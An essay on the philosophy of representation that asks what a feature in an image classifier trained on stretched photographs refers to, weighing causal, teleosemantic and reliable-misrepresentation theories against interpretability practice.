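# Whether Learned Visual Features Refer to Their Normal Causes, Tested by Training on Distorted Images

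## A network trained on stretched photographs, and what its features might refer to

A vision network takes in an image as a grid of numbers and produces a description of it, usually a label such as "wheel" or "dog". It learns to do this from a large collection of labelled photographs, and as it learns, it develops internal components that respond to recurring patterns such as edges or curves. Researchers call these components features and describe them as standing for things, so that an edge detector stands for edges and a wheel detector for wheels. Philosophers have long asked what makes this kind of description right or wrong when it is applied to perceptions and thoughts, and they still disagree. The question hardly matters in practice for ordinary photographs, because an object seen face-on has the same shape in the world and in the image, but it does matter for distorted photographs,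 where the two shapes differ.

Suppose a researcher trains a network from scratch on photographs stretched to 1.25 times their original height, with their width unchanged. The stretch factor, k, is 1.25. An outline's aspect ratio is its height divided by its width, so a circle has a ratio of 1 and a wide ellipse has a ratio below 1. A bicycle wheel photographed face-on has a ratio of 1 in the world but reaches the network as a tall ellipse with a ratio of 1.25. An oval serving dish hung on a wall, with a ratio of 0.8, reaches it as a circle, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. In general, an object of ratio a reaches the network with ratio ka. The network never receives an unstretched photograph during training, and the labels name kinds of object, so nothing in the training data records the stretch.

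After training, the researcher removes the stretch and shows the network an unaltered photograph of a hoop seen face-on. Its outline in the pixel grid is round, and it activates the feature that ellipses of ratio 0.8 activated throughout training. Is the network now wrong, and if so, about what?

### How a network comes to have features

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum, often just replacing negative sums with zero, and passes the result on. The weights start out random, so the network's first labels are no better than guesses. The training procedure compares each label with the correct one, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this over a very large number of images.

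Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe the typical result for image classification: early layers come to work as edge detectors, and later layers become sensitive to parts of objects and larger structures. Nobody chooses these features. A unit ends up responding to some pattern because responding to it helped bring the error down. In the stretched case oval dishes arrive round, so a unit that responds to round outlines helps the network label dishes. (The example takes for granted that the network has a feature for outline shape at all, which is an empirical matter.)

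Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recount in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that early work on image classifiers matched individual units to attributes such as red or vertical edge, and that many researchers now suspect that larger networks spread each feature over many units. The activations of a thousand units on one image can be treated as a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A feature spread over many units is a direction in that space, and it is strongly active when the point lies far along that direction.

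Williams and colleagues also complain, with some justification, that people use "feature" for both a component inside the network and a property outside it. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. Here "feature" always means the component, which is a unit or a direction in the network's activations that responds to a recurring pattern in the input.

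### Content, error and normal causes

A feature's content is the property it refers to, which determines whether a given activation is right or wrong. Rubner (2023), in *Theories of perceptual content and cases of reliable spatial misperception*, states that a perceptual state that represents a thing as having some property is accurate if and only if the thing has that property. If the thing lacks the property, the state misrepresents it.

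Many philosophers think that something can represent only if it can misrepresent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a belief that today is sunny, which must be false on days that are not sunny to count as that belief. Smoke indicates fire but cannot misrepresent it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same requirement to artificial networks. It considers a network that judges whether two shapes are the same and whose inner workings closely but imperfectly match a simple algorithm. Occasionally, the part of the network that registers sameness responds to two shapes that differ. It is natural to call this misrepresentation, which may help explain the wrong label that follows. The task defines the right answer there, but the network trained on stretched photographs was trained only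 to name objects, so its shape feature has no comparable standard.

The distal shape is an object's shape in the world. The image pattern is its shape on the retina or in the pixel grid, after any distortion. The oval dish in training has a distal ratio of 0.8 and an image ratio of 1, while both ratios are 1 for the unstretched hoop.

Rubner defines a normal cause of a perceptual state as a stimulus that would produce the state in a neurologically intact subject in its normal environment, with suitable lighting and the like. For a network, the natural counterpart is whatever would activate the feature when the network is undamaged and the images reach it as they did in training, including the stretch. Rubner adds that a state may have many normal causes, and that none of them need be present more than half the time the state occurs. In the example, a circular plate tilted back from the camera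 by about 37 degrees projects an ellipse of ratio 0.8, which the stretch also makes round, so tilted plates are among the feature's normal causes too. Considering only objects seen face-on leaves one distal ratio for each image ratio, but the puzzle remains.

### Four answers

The feature might refer to the distal ellipse, to the round image pattern, to circles in the world, or to nothing definite. Each possibility implies a different pair of conclusions about the dish and the hoop.

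| What the feature refers to | Dish of ratio 0.8, stretched, in training | Hoop of ratio 1, unstretched, after training |
|---|---|---|
| An ellipse of ratio 0.8 in the world | right | wrong |
| A round pattern in the image | right | right |
| A circle in the world | wrong | right |
| Nothing definite | no verdict | no verdict |

The network's weights, activations and outputs are the same in every row, so recording them more carefully on these two images would not help anyone choose among the rows.

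The first answer, a natural one if we think of the feature as a detector, is that it refers to wide ellipses in front of the camera. These made it fire throughout training, and it was useful because the labels applied to dishes, not to arrangements of pixels. On this reading, the network misjudges the unstretched hoop much as people misjudge shapes on their first day with strong new glasses, and the error is measurable, since the feature represents a ratio of 1 as 0.8.

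But the feature has tracked the round image pattern just as reliably. That pattern was present every time the feature fired in training, and it is present again when the hoop appears. If the feature refers to the pattern, however, it can hardly ever be wrong. The network may well label the hoop "serving dish", but that mistake then occurs in the later layers, which infer a dish from a round pattern. This answer looks unattractive for human vision. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people see a chair across the room as a solid object at a distance and not as a pattern of firings in their retinas; otherwise they would not try to walk over and sit on it. The comparison is weaker for a network that only outputs labels.

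If the feature refers to circles, it was wrong about every dish in training, even though the network labelled the dishes correctly. That seems perverse at first, since no circle seen face-on ever activated the feature in training, but human vision may offer a parallel. Rubner cites experiments by Hibbard and colleagues (2012) in which people judged ellipses of ratio 0.87 to be circular on average. If those people were in a state that represents circles, then a state can represent circles even if circles don't normally produce it. Any argument that the network's feature refers to circles would have to rest on something other than its causal history, perhaps on how it is connected to whatever registers height and width.

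The fourth answer has two versions. Either the feature represents nothing, or it represents something but no fact settles which of the first three rows is correct. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, gives an example that makes the first version tempting. The diameter of a coin in someone's pocket varies with the temperature of both the air and the person's body. Fodor sees no reason to say that the diameter really represents one of these temperatures and that the other merely interferes. A thermometer differs only because it is *for* measuring something.

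### The disjunction problem

The causes that make a feature fire do not by themselves settle what it refers to. The simplest theory of content holds that a state refers to whatever causes it, which leaves no room for error. Suppose a state is supposed to refer to horses, but a cow sets it off on a dark night. We would like to say that the state has misrepresented the cow as a horse. But if the state refers to whatever causes it, then it refers to horses or cows on dark nights, so it is right about the cow. The same argument applies to any apparent error, because each one adds its own cause to the content. Boghossian makes this argument in *Naturalizing Content* with a "deceptively horsey looking cow" and concludes that a theory of this kind cannot make sense of error. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the content.

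An obvious repair is to count only the causes that produced the state while it was being learned. The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed this in 1981. On his account, a teacher makes sure that only horses, say, produce the state during the learning period, and if anything else produces it later, that is an error. Fodor calls this "ingenious but hopeless". He doubts that learning ever stops at a definite moment. He also argues that a cow on a dark night would have produced the state if one had appeared during training. If we count such possibilities, training linked the state to horses or cows on dark nights, which is the disjunction the repair was meant to remove.

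Fodor's argument fits a trained network unusually well because a researcher can carry out the test that remains a conjecture for a human learner. If the researcher saves the weights on the last day of training and feeds in an unstretched hoop, the feature fires. Training had therefore tied the feature to the disjunction "dishes of ratio 0.8 with the stretch or hoops without it". Other cases can be added, such as an ellipse of ratio 0.5 stretched by a factor of 2. These cases have only the round pattern in the pixel grid in common, so a purely causal theory tends towards the second answer, on which the feature was never wrong.

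Dretske could reply that the teacher would have corrected the state if the misleading case had come up in training. Fodor rejects this reply, both on general grounds and on Dretske's behalf, because it makes content depend on the teacher's intentions, which already have content. In a network, the labels and the training procedure do the correcting, and they would have corrected the network for calling a hoop a "serving dish". But they correct the final output, and the resulting changes might fall mostly on the later layers and leave the feature much as it was. The correction therefore does not show what the feature referred to.

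A related difficulty is deciding how far back along the chain of causes to look for what a feature refers to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* asks why a state that a dog produces should refer to the dog rather than to its projection on the retina. Appealing to normal conditions does not help, it notes, because the projection is present under normal conditions too. Dretske's example of the same problem is certain ocean bacteria, whose tiny internal magnets steer them along the earth's magnetic field, down into the oxygen-free sediment where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their death. The bacteria's magnets have then misfired if they indicate oxygen-free water, but have worked perfectly if they indicate the direction of the local field. Removing the stretch from the photographs is like bringing in the bar magnet, because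 it breaks a link that had always held before and leaves open which of the two linked things the feature referred to.

Some philosophers have tried to solve this problem by restricting a state's content to its normal causes or to what the state was selected to do. Others allow that a state can be wrong about its normal cause every time. Still others determine a state's content by what the system does with the state instead of by what produces it.

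### Labelling features by what activates them

Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what networks do by their inner workings, face this problem whenever they name a feature. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) describes the common practice of finding out what typically makes a unit fire and, if it is cats, taking the unit to represent cats. Suppose two researchers do this for the feature in the example. One looks at the original photographs that activate it most strongly, finds wide ellipses, and labels it "wide ellipse". The other looks at the same photographs as the network received them and labels it "circle" because the shapes there are circles. Both have followed the usual procedure correctly. If the photographs had been ordinary ones, both would have written "circle", and neither would have had reason to ask whether the word meant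 a shape in the world or a shape in the pixels.

Chalmers describes a second practice, altering a feature's activity and observing the effect on the output. This guards against features that merely correlate with a property and play no causal role in the network. It is less help in deciding whether the round-pattern feature refers to wide ellipses in the world or round patterns in the grid. If the researchers turn the feature up, the network will presumably lean towards "serving dish", because that label went with the feature in training, but the label went equally with the ellipses and the round patterns.

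Landau and Keren use the general point to argue against a recent claim that large models are converging on a shared picture of reality. The evidence for that claim is that different models' activations vary across inputs in similar ways. Landau and Keren argue that such similarities cannot show why an internal state has one content rather than another. The activations of two networks trained on the same stretched photographs might vary in almost exactly the same way, but this would not settle whether their shared feature refers to the dish or to the circle in the pixels.

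## The view that a feature refers to what normally causes it

Two researchers can agree about everything a feature does and still disagree about whether it refers to wide ellipses or to circles. A natural way to settle this is to look at what normally causes the feature. Philosophers who take this approach defend tracking theories, which say that causal, informational or functional links between a state and the world determine what the state refers to.

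Links of this kind are physical facts that hold whether or not anyone looks inside the network, so on a tracking theory a feature can have meaning without an interpreter. This is an advantage because an interpreter's thoughts also have content, and a theory that relied on them would still have to explain where that content comes from.

The approach also matches scientific practice. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers use the word "representation". In the most permissive usage, which is common in machine learning, an internal state represents anything it statistically depends on. Neuroscientists who find that a neuron's responses correlate with some property of a stimulus often treat the responses as a code for that property.

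Correlation alone does not determine what a feature refers to, though. Baker and colleagues give the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch next to a darker one. Such a cell correlates with edges in the image, boundaries between objects and bits of texture, so on the permissive usage it represents all three. Correlation also cannot account for error. A person wearing prism glasses that flip the image will reach to the wrong side, even though their visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's.

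Most tracking theorists therefore add that a state has a function, something it is supposed to do. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, and a state can likewise have the function of registering faces even when an electrical socket sets it off. Fodor tried to explain how a state can be in error without appealing to functions.

### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Rubner quotes the 1990 version of Fodor's theory, on which a state refers to Fs if two conditions hold:

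1. There is a lawful connection between being an F and causing the state.
2. If other properties are also lawfully connected with causing the state, those connections depend on the connection with Fs, which does not depend on them.

Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) illustrates the idea with mules painted to look like zebras. The mules make people think of zebras only because zebras do. If zebras stopped making people think of zebras, the mules would stop too, but if people learned to spot the paint, zebras would still make them think of zebras. The thought therefore refers to zebras and is wrong when a painted mule causes it.

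In the network trained with a stretch factor of 1.25, three things activate the feature: round patterns in the pixel grid, ellipses of ratio 0.8 when the stretch is on, and circles when it is off. If someone changed the weights so that round patterns no longer activated the feature, ellipses and circles would stop activating it too. But switching the stretch off breaks only the ellipses' connection to the feature, and switching it on breaks only the circles' connection. Both connections therefore depend on the one between round patterns and the feature, which depends on neither. By Fodor's conditions, then, the feature refers to the round pattern, and its response to the unstretched hoop is correct.

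Excluding image patterns from the candidates would not make the feature refer to a shape in the world. Its connections with ellipses and with circles do not depend on each other, so neither shape would meet the second condition. The theory works better for a concept such as cow than for the outline feature. A single pattern activates the outline feature, but cows look different from the front, from behind and at a distance, and no single pattern causes every thought of a cow.

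### How training could supply a function

The other two versions rely on functions, which philosophers usually explain by natural selection. Neander, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an organ's function as whatever earlier organs of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so caused the genes for that organ to be selected. Hearts make a noise, but the noise didn't help those ancestors survive or reproduce, so making it is not a function of the heart.

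A network has no ancestors on which natural selection could have acted, but many defenders of teleosemantics, the family of theories that tie content to function, hold that learning can also give a system functions. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, describes a person who learns to press one key when a certain image appears because doing so earns points. The habit exists because of its past effects, and natural selection explains the heart in the same way. Shea says that a system has a task function when it produces an outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions, and when that outcome was either deliberately designed or stabilised by natural selection, learning or the survival of the organism. Shea applies this to artificial networks too, because training replaces the connection weights that lead to wrong outputs and keeps those that lead to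 right ones.

Goldstein and Levinstein compare training with evolution. Weights that reduce error tend to persist, much as traits that increase fitness do, and the function of a configuration of weights is its role in reducing error. Mutations are random, whereas training adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the error. They consider this an important difference but don't think it matters here, because both processes set a standard for doing well or badly. That seems right, and if anything, the directed adjustments make it easier to explain why a given weight has its value.

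A more serious doubt is whether the standard applies to single features. Training lowers the error of the whole network, and a network could label everything correctly even if each feature responded to a mix of unrelated things, as long as the mixtures cancelled out in later layers. Training does calculate a separate adjustment for every weight, but each adjustment is meant to reduce the total error given what the rest of the network is doing, which need not make a feature respond to a single property.

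Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects that teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals without language, whose states helped them to feed and flee, and that it loses this credibility when applied to systems selected for producing adequate language. The objection is aimed at Mollo and Millière, who take the opposite view of language models. A similar but weaker objection can be raised about image classifiers. Training rewards a classifier for matching a label in a file, and nothing happens to it if it mistakes a hoop for a dish. But the labels go with real dishes in the photographs, and the network could not have matched them without responding to something that dishes have in common.

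### Neander and Millikan on the stretched network

If training does confer functions, we can apply informational teleosemantics, which Rubner states as the view that a perceptual state represents things as F if it has the function of carrying information about Fs. A state R carries information about Fs when its occurrence changes the probability that an F is present, p(F | R) ≠ p(F), either because Fs cause R or because something else causes both. Suppose ellipses of ratio 0.8 appear in 2% of the training photographs but in 60% of those that activate the feature. The feature then carries information about such ellipses. It also carries information about dishes, tables and round patterns, so its function has to determine which one of these it represents.

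Neander's theory does this with two conditions. A sensory state refers to C if

1. selection favoured the system for producing the state in response to C; and
2. if selection also favoured producing it in response to something closer along the causal chain, such as light reflected from C, that was because responding to the closer thing was a means of responding to C, and not the reverse.

The standard example is a frog that snaps at flies. On Neander's view, the frog's visual state refers to something small, dark and moving. It does not refer to food, because the frog's eyes and brain cannot detect nutritional value, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that frogs never had. So the frog makes no visual error when it snaps at a pellet of the right size, but it does when brain damage makes it snap at an experimenter's hand.

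In the stretched network, training favoured a feature that responded to ellipses of ratio 0.8 by firing for round patterns. The feature therefore refers to the ellipses and misrepresents the hoop. It does not refer to serving dishes as such, because an oval piece of cardboard would activate it equally well.

Ruth Millikan starts from the users of a state. On her theory, a representation stands between a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which responds to it, and the two must have evolved or learned to cooperate. The content is whatever the representation has to correspond to if the consumer is to do its job in the way that consumers of its type did it when they were successful in the past. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger nearby, so the splash means danger, however many false alarms there may be. (Many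 interpreters take this to mean that the consumer alone fixes the content. Millikan rejects that reading and has given producers more weight in later work.)

The correspondence has to be systematic. When honey bees dance to direct other bees to nectar, the length and direction of the dance correspond to the distance and direction of the flight. Suppose that the network has a series of outline features, each responding to a different image ratio r, with the early layers as the producer and the later layers as the consumer. During training, the later layers found the right labels when the feature for image ratio r corresponded to an object of ratio r/1.25. By this rule, the feature for round patterns refers to a ratio of 0.8, and the feature for tall ellipses of ratio 1.25 refers to circles, so the hoop has activated the wrong feature.

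It is less clear that Millikan's theory makes the content a shape. On her theory, the frog's signal means "food", because the snapping was useful only when food was present. By the same reasoning, when the later layers answered "serving dish", their success depended on a serving dish being present, and the exact ratio did not matter. Paul Pietroski raised this kind of objection with an invented species, the kimu, that climbs hills at dawn to look at red things and so happens to escape predators in the valley. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the state that red things produce in the kimu means that there are fewer predators this way. If the network's later layers use the feature for only one label, "dish" is hard to rule out. If they also use it for ponds, hats and mirrors, the common factor is an oval outline. On either reading, the feature misrepresents the hoop.

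### The distance problem

On Fodor's theory, then, the feature refers to the image pattern, while on Neander's and Millikan's it refers to something in the world. All three theories start from regular causes, but for objects seen face-on, those regularities favour neither answer, because the distal ratio a and the image ratio 1.25a each determine the other. Rescaling a quantity does not change how much a state R reveals about it, so I(R; a) = I(R; 1.25a), where I is mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Once tilted objects are included, the feature carries more information about the image than about the object. The feature depends on the object only through the image, so by a basic theorem of information theory it cannot carry more information about the object than about the image. A theory on which a feature refers to its best correlate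 would therefore never favour the object over the image.

Dretske, who used the magnetic bacteria to raise this problem, thought flexible learning could solve it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that having several ways to detect something is not enough. If the bacteria could also find oxygen-free water by its darkness, their internal state might simply indicate "magnetic north or reduced light". But if a creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, there is no complete list of nearer causes for its state to indicate. An ordinary classifier is much less flexible. Its only input is the pixel grid, and its weights usually stay fixed after training.

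Neander's second condition is less demanding, and the stretched network seems to meet it. Responding to round patterns lowered the error because dishes produced those patterns, but it is not true that responding to dishes lowered the error because they produced round patterns. (Some philosophers doubt that the condition fits with the rest of the theory. Peter Schulte thinks it does, but argues that it gives doubtful results for smell.) However, what the feature refers to under this condition depends on facts that cannot be found by examining the network. A second researcher could skip the stretch and photograph specially built objects, each 1.25 times as tall as the ordinary kind. Apart from small differences of perspective and lighting, the pixels and labels would be the same, and training from the same starting weights would produce the same network. But the round patterns would have come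 from round dishes, so the feature in this second network would refer to circles and be right about the hoop.

Defenders of teleosemantics can accept this, since most of them already think that two physically identical brains may represent different things. It is more awkward for interpretability researchers because, if Neander is right, they can't tell whether the feature refers to circles or ellipses without finding out how the photographs were made.

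Another reply appeals to how the rest of the system uses the state. On Millikan's theory, a frog's visual state cannot refer to reflected light or an image on the retina, because neither feeds the frog. Shea extends this reasoning to networks. One example is ALCOVE, a small network that Shea supposes has learned to sort objects into two boxes. Its input units respond to features such as size and brightness, its middle units to particular objects, and its output units to categories. Shea also considers JIM, a larger network with a layer that detects simple three-dimensional shapes. Shea concludes that this layer represents the shapes of objects rather than the ways objects affect the system's sensors, because correlations with objects best explain how the system succeeds at its task.

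Shea's rough test for this is to ask which correlation would most improve performance if it were stronger and most harm it if it were weaker. The outline feature already follows round patterns almost perfectly, so strengthening that correlation would help little. Its correlation with ellipses of ratio 0.8 is looser, because it also fires for round plates tilted back by 37 degrees. If it fired for the dishes but not the plates, the network would confuse the two less often. The test therefore favours the shape in the world, at least if the labels distinguish dishes from plates. If both were labelled "tableware", confusing them would not affect performance.

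A stronger correlation with dishes themselves would help too. Shea faces the same problem with ALCOVE, where the test doesn't settle whether the middle units represent individual objects or their categories. He chooses individual objects because, if the middle units represented categories, the category would appear twice and the middle step would explain nothing. By the same reasoning, the outline feature represents a shape, and only the output represents the kind of object.

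This is the best argument that a plain classifier's feature refers to something beyond the image, but it depends on how we describe the task. Shea's sorting network affects the world by putting objects into boxes, but a classifier produces a word, and we could describe its task as attaching the right word to a pixel grid.

The remaining reply appeals to constancy, the ability to register the same property from different viewpoints. *autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that when a system has mechanisms that compensate for changing conditions, it refers to whatever those mechanisms hold steady, and counts as fooled when it loses track of that. Human vision has such mechanisms, which is why a plate on a table looks more or less round from any chair, but the outline feature does not. When a dish of ratio 0.8 tilts back by 37 degrees,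 its height in the image shrinks by a fifth, the pattern is no longer round, and the feature stops firing even though the dish has not changed shape. When a round plate tilts by the same amount, the feature starts firing. The pattern in the grid is what stays the same across all the cases in which the feature fires.

Later layers may do better, since a network that has to label dishes from many angles needs features that respond to a dish at any of those angles. But those layers could be responding consistently to the kind of object and not to its height and width. A frozen network also does not compensate for a change in the stretch. Shea mentions that people who put on prism goggles soon learn to reach correctly again, because they can see where their hand has gone. The classifier gets no such feedback after training.

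### Functions from deployment

Every function considered so far comes from training. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, argues that functions should not be based on training, because AI systems are artefacts and people often use them for something other than what they were trained to do. On this account, a system has the function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X, and a component has the function of doing whatever it does that contributes to X.

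A component can have a function without people knowing anything about it. Roman concrete is unusually durable in seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know this, but according to the abstract, forming the plates was still the minerals' function because it helped the concrete do what the Romans wanted it to do. The argument for preferring such functions is that interpretability researchers generally want to explain how a model performs its current tasks, and its history is irrelevant to that.

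Suppose a company starts using the stretched network on ordinary photographs, where the feature fires for circles. If function comes from training, the feature still refers to ellipses of ratio 0.8 and misrepresents every hoop. On the deployment account, it is hard to find any function for the feature, because the later layers turn its firing into the label "serving dish", so the firing does not help to label anything. If the company then retrains only the later layers, firing for circles becomes useful, and the feature comes to refer to circles without any change in its own weights. Shea's account would probably have the same result after retraining, because it counts recent learning. The two accounts differ in the period after the users have changed the task and before the network has learned it.

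The problem is that content then depends on what people intend, and intentions already have content. Shea accepts design as a source of functions but, for this reason, leaves it out of the explanation of where content originally comes from. The training account doesn't have this problem, even though people wrote the labels. Training requires only that the word "dish" accompanies photographs of dishes, and the weights change in the same way whether or not anyone understands the word.

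### Misrepresentation as a barrier for interpretability

The philosopher Steve Petersen and the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth brought this debate to interpretability researchers in an online dialogue, *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*. Wentworth describes a network with an internal direction for horses that sometimes fires by mistake at a cow in the dark. Researchers looking for a direction that fires if and only if a horse is present will not find one. They may conclude that this direction stands for several unrelated things, when it stands for horses and sometimes misfires. To discover that, they would have to ask both what the direction does and what training optimised it for.

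Petersen adds that the system should be wrong by its own standard. A sentence in Wikipedia can be false only because readers understand it in a certain way. Petersen suspects the same is true when we say a classifier has mistaken a raccoon for a cat, since the standard it failed to meet is ours. Functions would give the system a standard of its own. Wentworth is more guarded, saying that teleosemantics may not be the right solution but at least addresses the problem, which correlations do not.

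Several commenters on the dialogue were unconvinced. One pointed out that if nobody's ancestors ever met a cow at night, selection never acted against confusing one with a horse, so past selection gives us no reason to call the confusion a malfunction. The commenter suggested instead that the response is a malfunction if later selection or learning would remove it, for example after a friend says that the animal had horns. The same applies to the hoop, which never appeared unstretched in training. Shea rejects forward-looking functions of this sort because almost any behaviour might be reinforced in some circumstances, and because later events cannot explain why the system behaves as it does now.

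Another commenter thought the researchers' choice of labels caused the problem, and that allowing "looks like a horse" as a label would leave no mismatch to explain. This is the image-pattern answer again, on which the direction can hardly ever be wrong. A practical warning was that the tools researchers use to find features are imperfect, so a cat feature that fires at raccoons may be a product of the tool. Even if the network's cat detector does make this mistake, later parts of the network may correct it.

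The most developed reply doesn't appeal to functions. It proposes that a state that fires in response to a cow in the dark is mistaken if and only if it leads to bad predictions, for example about what a flashlight would reveal. If the observer expects brown fur or black and white patches with equal probability, the state may mean "horse or cow at night". If the observer confidently expects a horse and the light shows a cow, the observer was objectively wrong. The commenter adds that we can be right or wrong in telling stars from comets, though neither matters much to our evolutionary fitness. That example is a stronger objection to theories that rely on evolution alone than to Shea's, which includes learning. Replying to a similar comment that ties beliefs to expected observations, Wentworth calls that view much closer to his own and says that he and Petersen sometimes argue about it.

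The proposal gives odd results for the stretched network, because the network only predicts labels. If it labels the hoop a serving dish, the feature has contributed to a bad prediction and so was mistaken. But an unstretched round wall clock activates the feature in the same way, and the network may well label the clock correctly because of its hands and numerals. In that case the feature was not mistaken, although the two outlines are identical. The feature could be wrong about shape in the commenter's sense only if it fed into something that depends on shape, such as a robot hand that closes on the rim of a dish.

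## The view that a feature can be wrong about its normal cause every time

On Neander's and Millikan's theories, the feature for round patterns refers to whatever made its firing useful, so it was right about the dishes throughout training. The theories therefore rule out in advance the third of the four answers, that the feature refers to circles and was wrong about every dish. Some philosophers think a theory of content should leave this possibility open, since a state might be useful and well established and still be wrong every time it occurs.

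### Mendelovici's argument

Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, starts from the statistical distinction between a reliable test, which gives much the same result each time, and a valid one, which measures what it is supposed to measure. Students who retake the SAT, an American college entrance exam, get about the same score, but critics say the exam predicts success at college poorly. If the critics are right, the SAT is reliable but not valid, and presumably measures something else, perhaps hours of preparation or parents' income. Mental states could similarly respond to one property while representing another. Mendelovici calls this reliable misrepresentation, or "getting things wrong in the same way all the time".

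Her main example is colour. Suppose that objects reflect light in various ways but none of them has the simple property of redness that we seem to see. Every experience of red would then be wrong but still useful. A driver who always sees their car as red can find it in a car park by looking for red, whether or not the car has that property. To recognise a thing, or to tell it from other things, we only need a state that responds to it consistently. Prettyman makes a related proposal in *Perceptual Precision*, that perceptual experience is designed for fine discrimination of the properties most useful for action, even at some loss of accuracy.

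An image classifier does little more than tell things apart. So if the feature in the stretched network represented every oval dish as a circle, the network could still label the dishes just as well, as long as wheels activated a different feature.

Mendelovici argues that tracking theories cannot allow for a state that reliably misrepresents. On these theories, a state gets its content from its links with the world in certain conditions, such as those in which it helped our ancestors. The state cannot be wrong in those conditions, so whenever it is wrong, something else must have gone wrong too, such as the lighting or the environment. But a state that reliably misrepresents may do so when nothing else has gone wrong.

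Suppose a state R represents P but responds to Q. If it also responded to Q in our ancestors, then responding to Q helped them, so according to teleosemantics R represents Q and is accurate. A teleosemanticist can allow R to be wrong every time if our ancestors lived among Ps and we live among Qs. But this wouldn't last, because responding to Q now helps us, and after enough generations of selection R will represent Q.

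Fodor's theory has a different problem. It says that R represents P only if the link between any other cause, Q, and R depends on the link between P and R. One test of this dependence is whether Qs would still cause R in the nearest possible situation where Ps do not. If R is always wrong, that situation is the actual one, and Qs do cause R in it, so by this test the dependence does not hold. Fodor could reply that a law connects P with R even though no P ever causes R, just as there might be a law about what unicorn horn does to poisoned water. Mendelovici finds this contrived, because a strong link that operates every day would have to depend on one that never operates.

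She argues that a theory of content should not settle whether any of our states reliably misrepresent, though she does not try to show in this paper that any do. First, a theory that rules this out would also rule out some attractive explanations in psychology. We can tell objects apart by how heavy they feel, but we may also wrongly conclude that a heavy dictionary would be hard to lift on the moon. Perhaps our experience represents heaviness as belonging to the dictionary alone, while it responds to a relation between the dictionary and the earth, which would explain both the success and the mistake. Second, tracking theories make it too easy to prove that things exist. If I know that I have experiences of red and that they are useful, I could conclude that red things exist without examining any object's surface.

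The heaviness example suggests that the circle answer would be supported if the network could tell dishes from other things but drew wrong conclusions about them that would have been right about circles. But a classifier's only conclusions are its labels, and the network labelled the dishes correctly in training, so there are no mistakes to explain by saying that it represented them as circles.

### Artiga's defence of teleosemantics

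Artiga (2014), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, replies that teleosemantics allows far more error than Mendelovici suggests. Cockroaches have fine hairs at the rear that sense air movements. When the air moves fast enough, certain neurons fire and the cockroach runs. On Artiga's view, the firing means that a predator is near, because running was worth the effort only when there was one. Most of the alarms are probably false, but selection favoured the mechanism anyway because failing to run from a predator does so much more harm than running needlessly.

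Mendelovici had required only that most or all uses of a state be false, and the cockroach seems to meet that definition. In *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation* (2016), she accepts the correction and requires that all uses be false. Artiga also gives an example that meets this stricter requirement. A toad snaps at anything long and thin that moves lengthwise. A toad raised in a laboratory where the only such things are food pellets misrepresents them all its life, because its state's content comes from its ancestors and selection takes many generations to change it.

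Artiga concedes that if responding to Q explains why selection favoured a mechanism, and this has gone on long enough for evolution to act, then the mechanism's states cannot represent P. But he does not see this as an objection, since it only restates the theory. Mendelovici answers that a consequence can follow directly from a theory and still be unacceptable, and that she has given reasons for finding this one unacceptable.

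Artiga and Mendelovici also disagree about whether colours could fail to exist. Artiga accepts that if a property explains the selection of a mechanism, the property must once have existed, and he thinks scientists reason this way all the time. For example, some psychologists believe that evolution gave mammals a fear of spiders, and their critics object that only 0.1% of spider species are poisonous. Mendelovici replies that these critics need only say that the fear would not have been useful, and that a useful state need not be accurate. Artiga adds that if scientists found nothing for colour experiences to track, a teleosemanticist could say that the experiences represent nothing. Mendelovici points out that nobody could then think that there are no colours, because nobody would have the concept of colour.

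Her best argument is that tracking theorists already rely on knowledge of content that their theories do not provide. They consider the disjunction problem a problem because they find it obvious that the thought of a horse does not mean "horse or cow on a dark night". If we can know what a thought represents without relying on a tracking theory, we might also discover that a state represents something it does not track.

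This argument is much weaker when applied to a network. Mendelovici thinks we know what we represent mainly by introspection, which we cannot use on a classifier. She also allows evidence from inferences, behaviour and the brain, but a classifier's outputs and activations fit all the answers equally well. Her argument may remove an objection to the circle answer, but it gives no reason to accept it.

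### Rubner's definition

Rubner makes a narrower case based on experiments. For instance, people judge 30-degree angles to be about 33 degrees and ellipses with a ratio of 0.87 to be circular. *The Skewed View from Here* (2016) likewise argues that some normal visual misperceptions are systematic and widespread. Whether the experiments show errors in perception is a separate question, but we will assume for now that they do.

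Rubner's definition builds on the notion of carrying information. Fs are positively correlated with a perceptual state R if R carries information about Fs by making their presence more likely, so that p(F | R) > p(F). A state R is then a reliable misperception relative to F if and only if

1. R represents things as F; and
2. Fs are not positively correlated with R in this sense.

The definition does not cover alarms such as the cockroach's. Rubner takes an example from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in which a predator is present 20% of the time overall and 35% of the time when the alarm state occurs. The alarm state is usually wrong, but a predator is still more likely to be present when it occurs.

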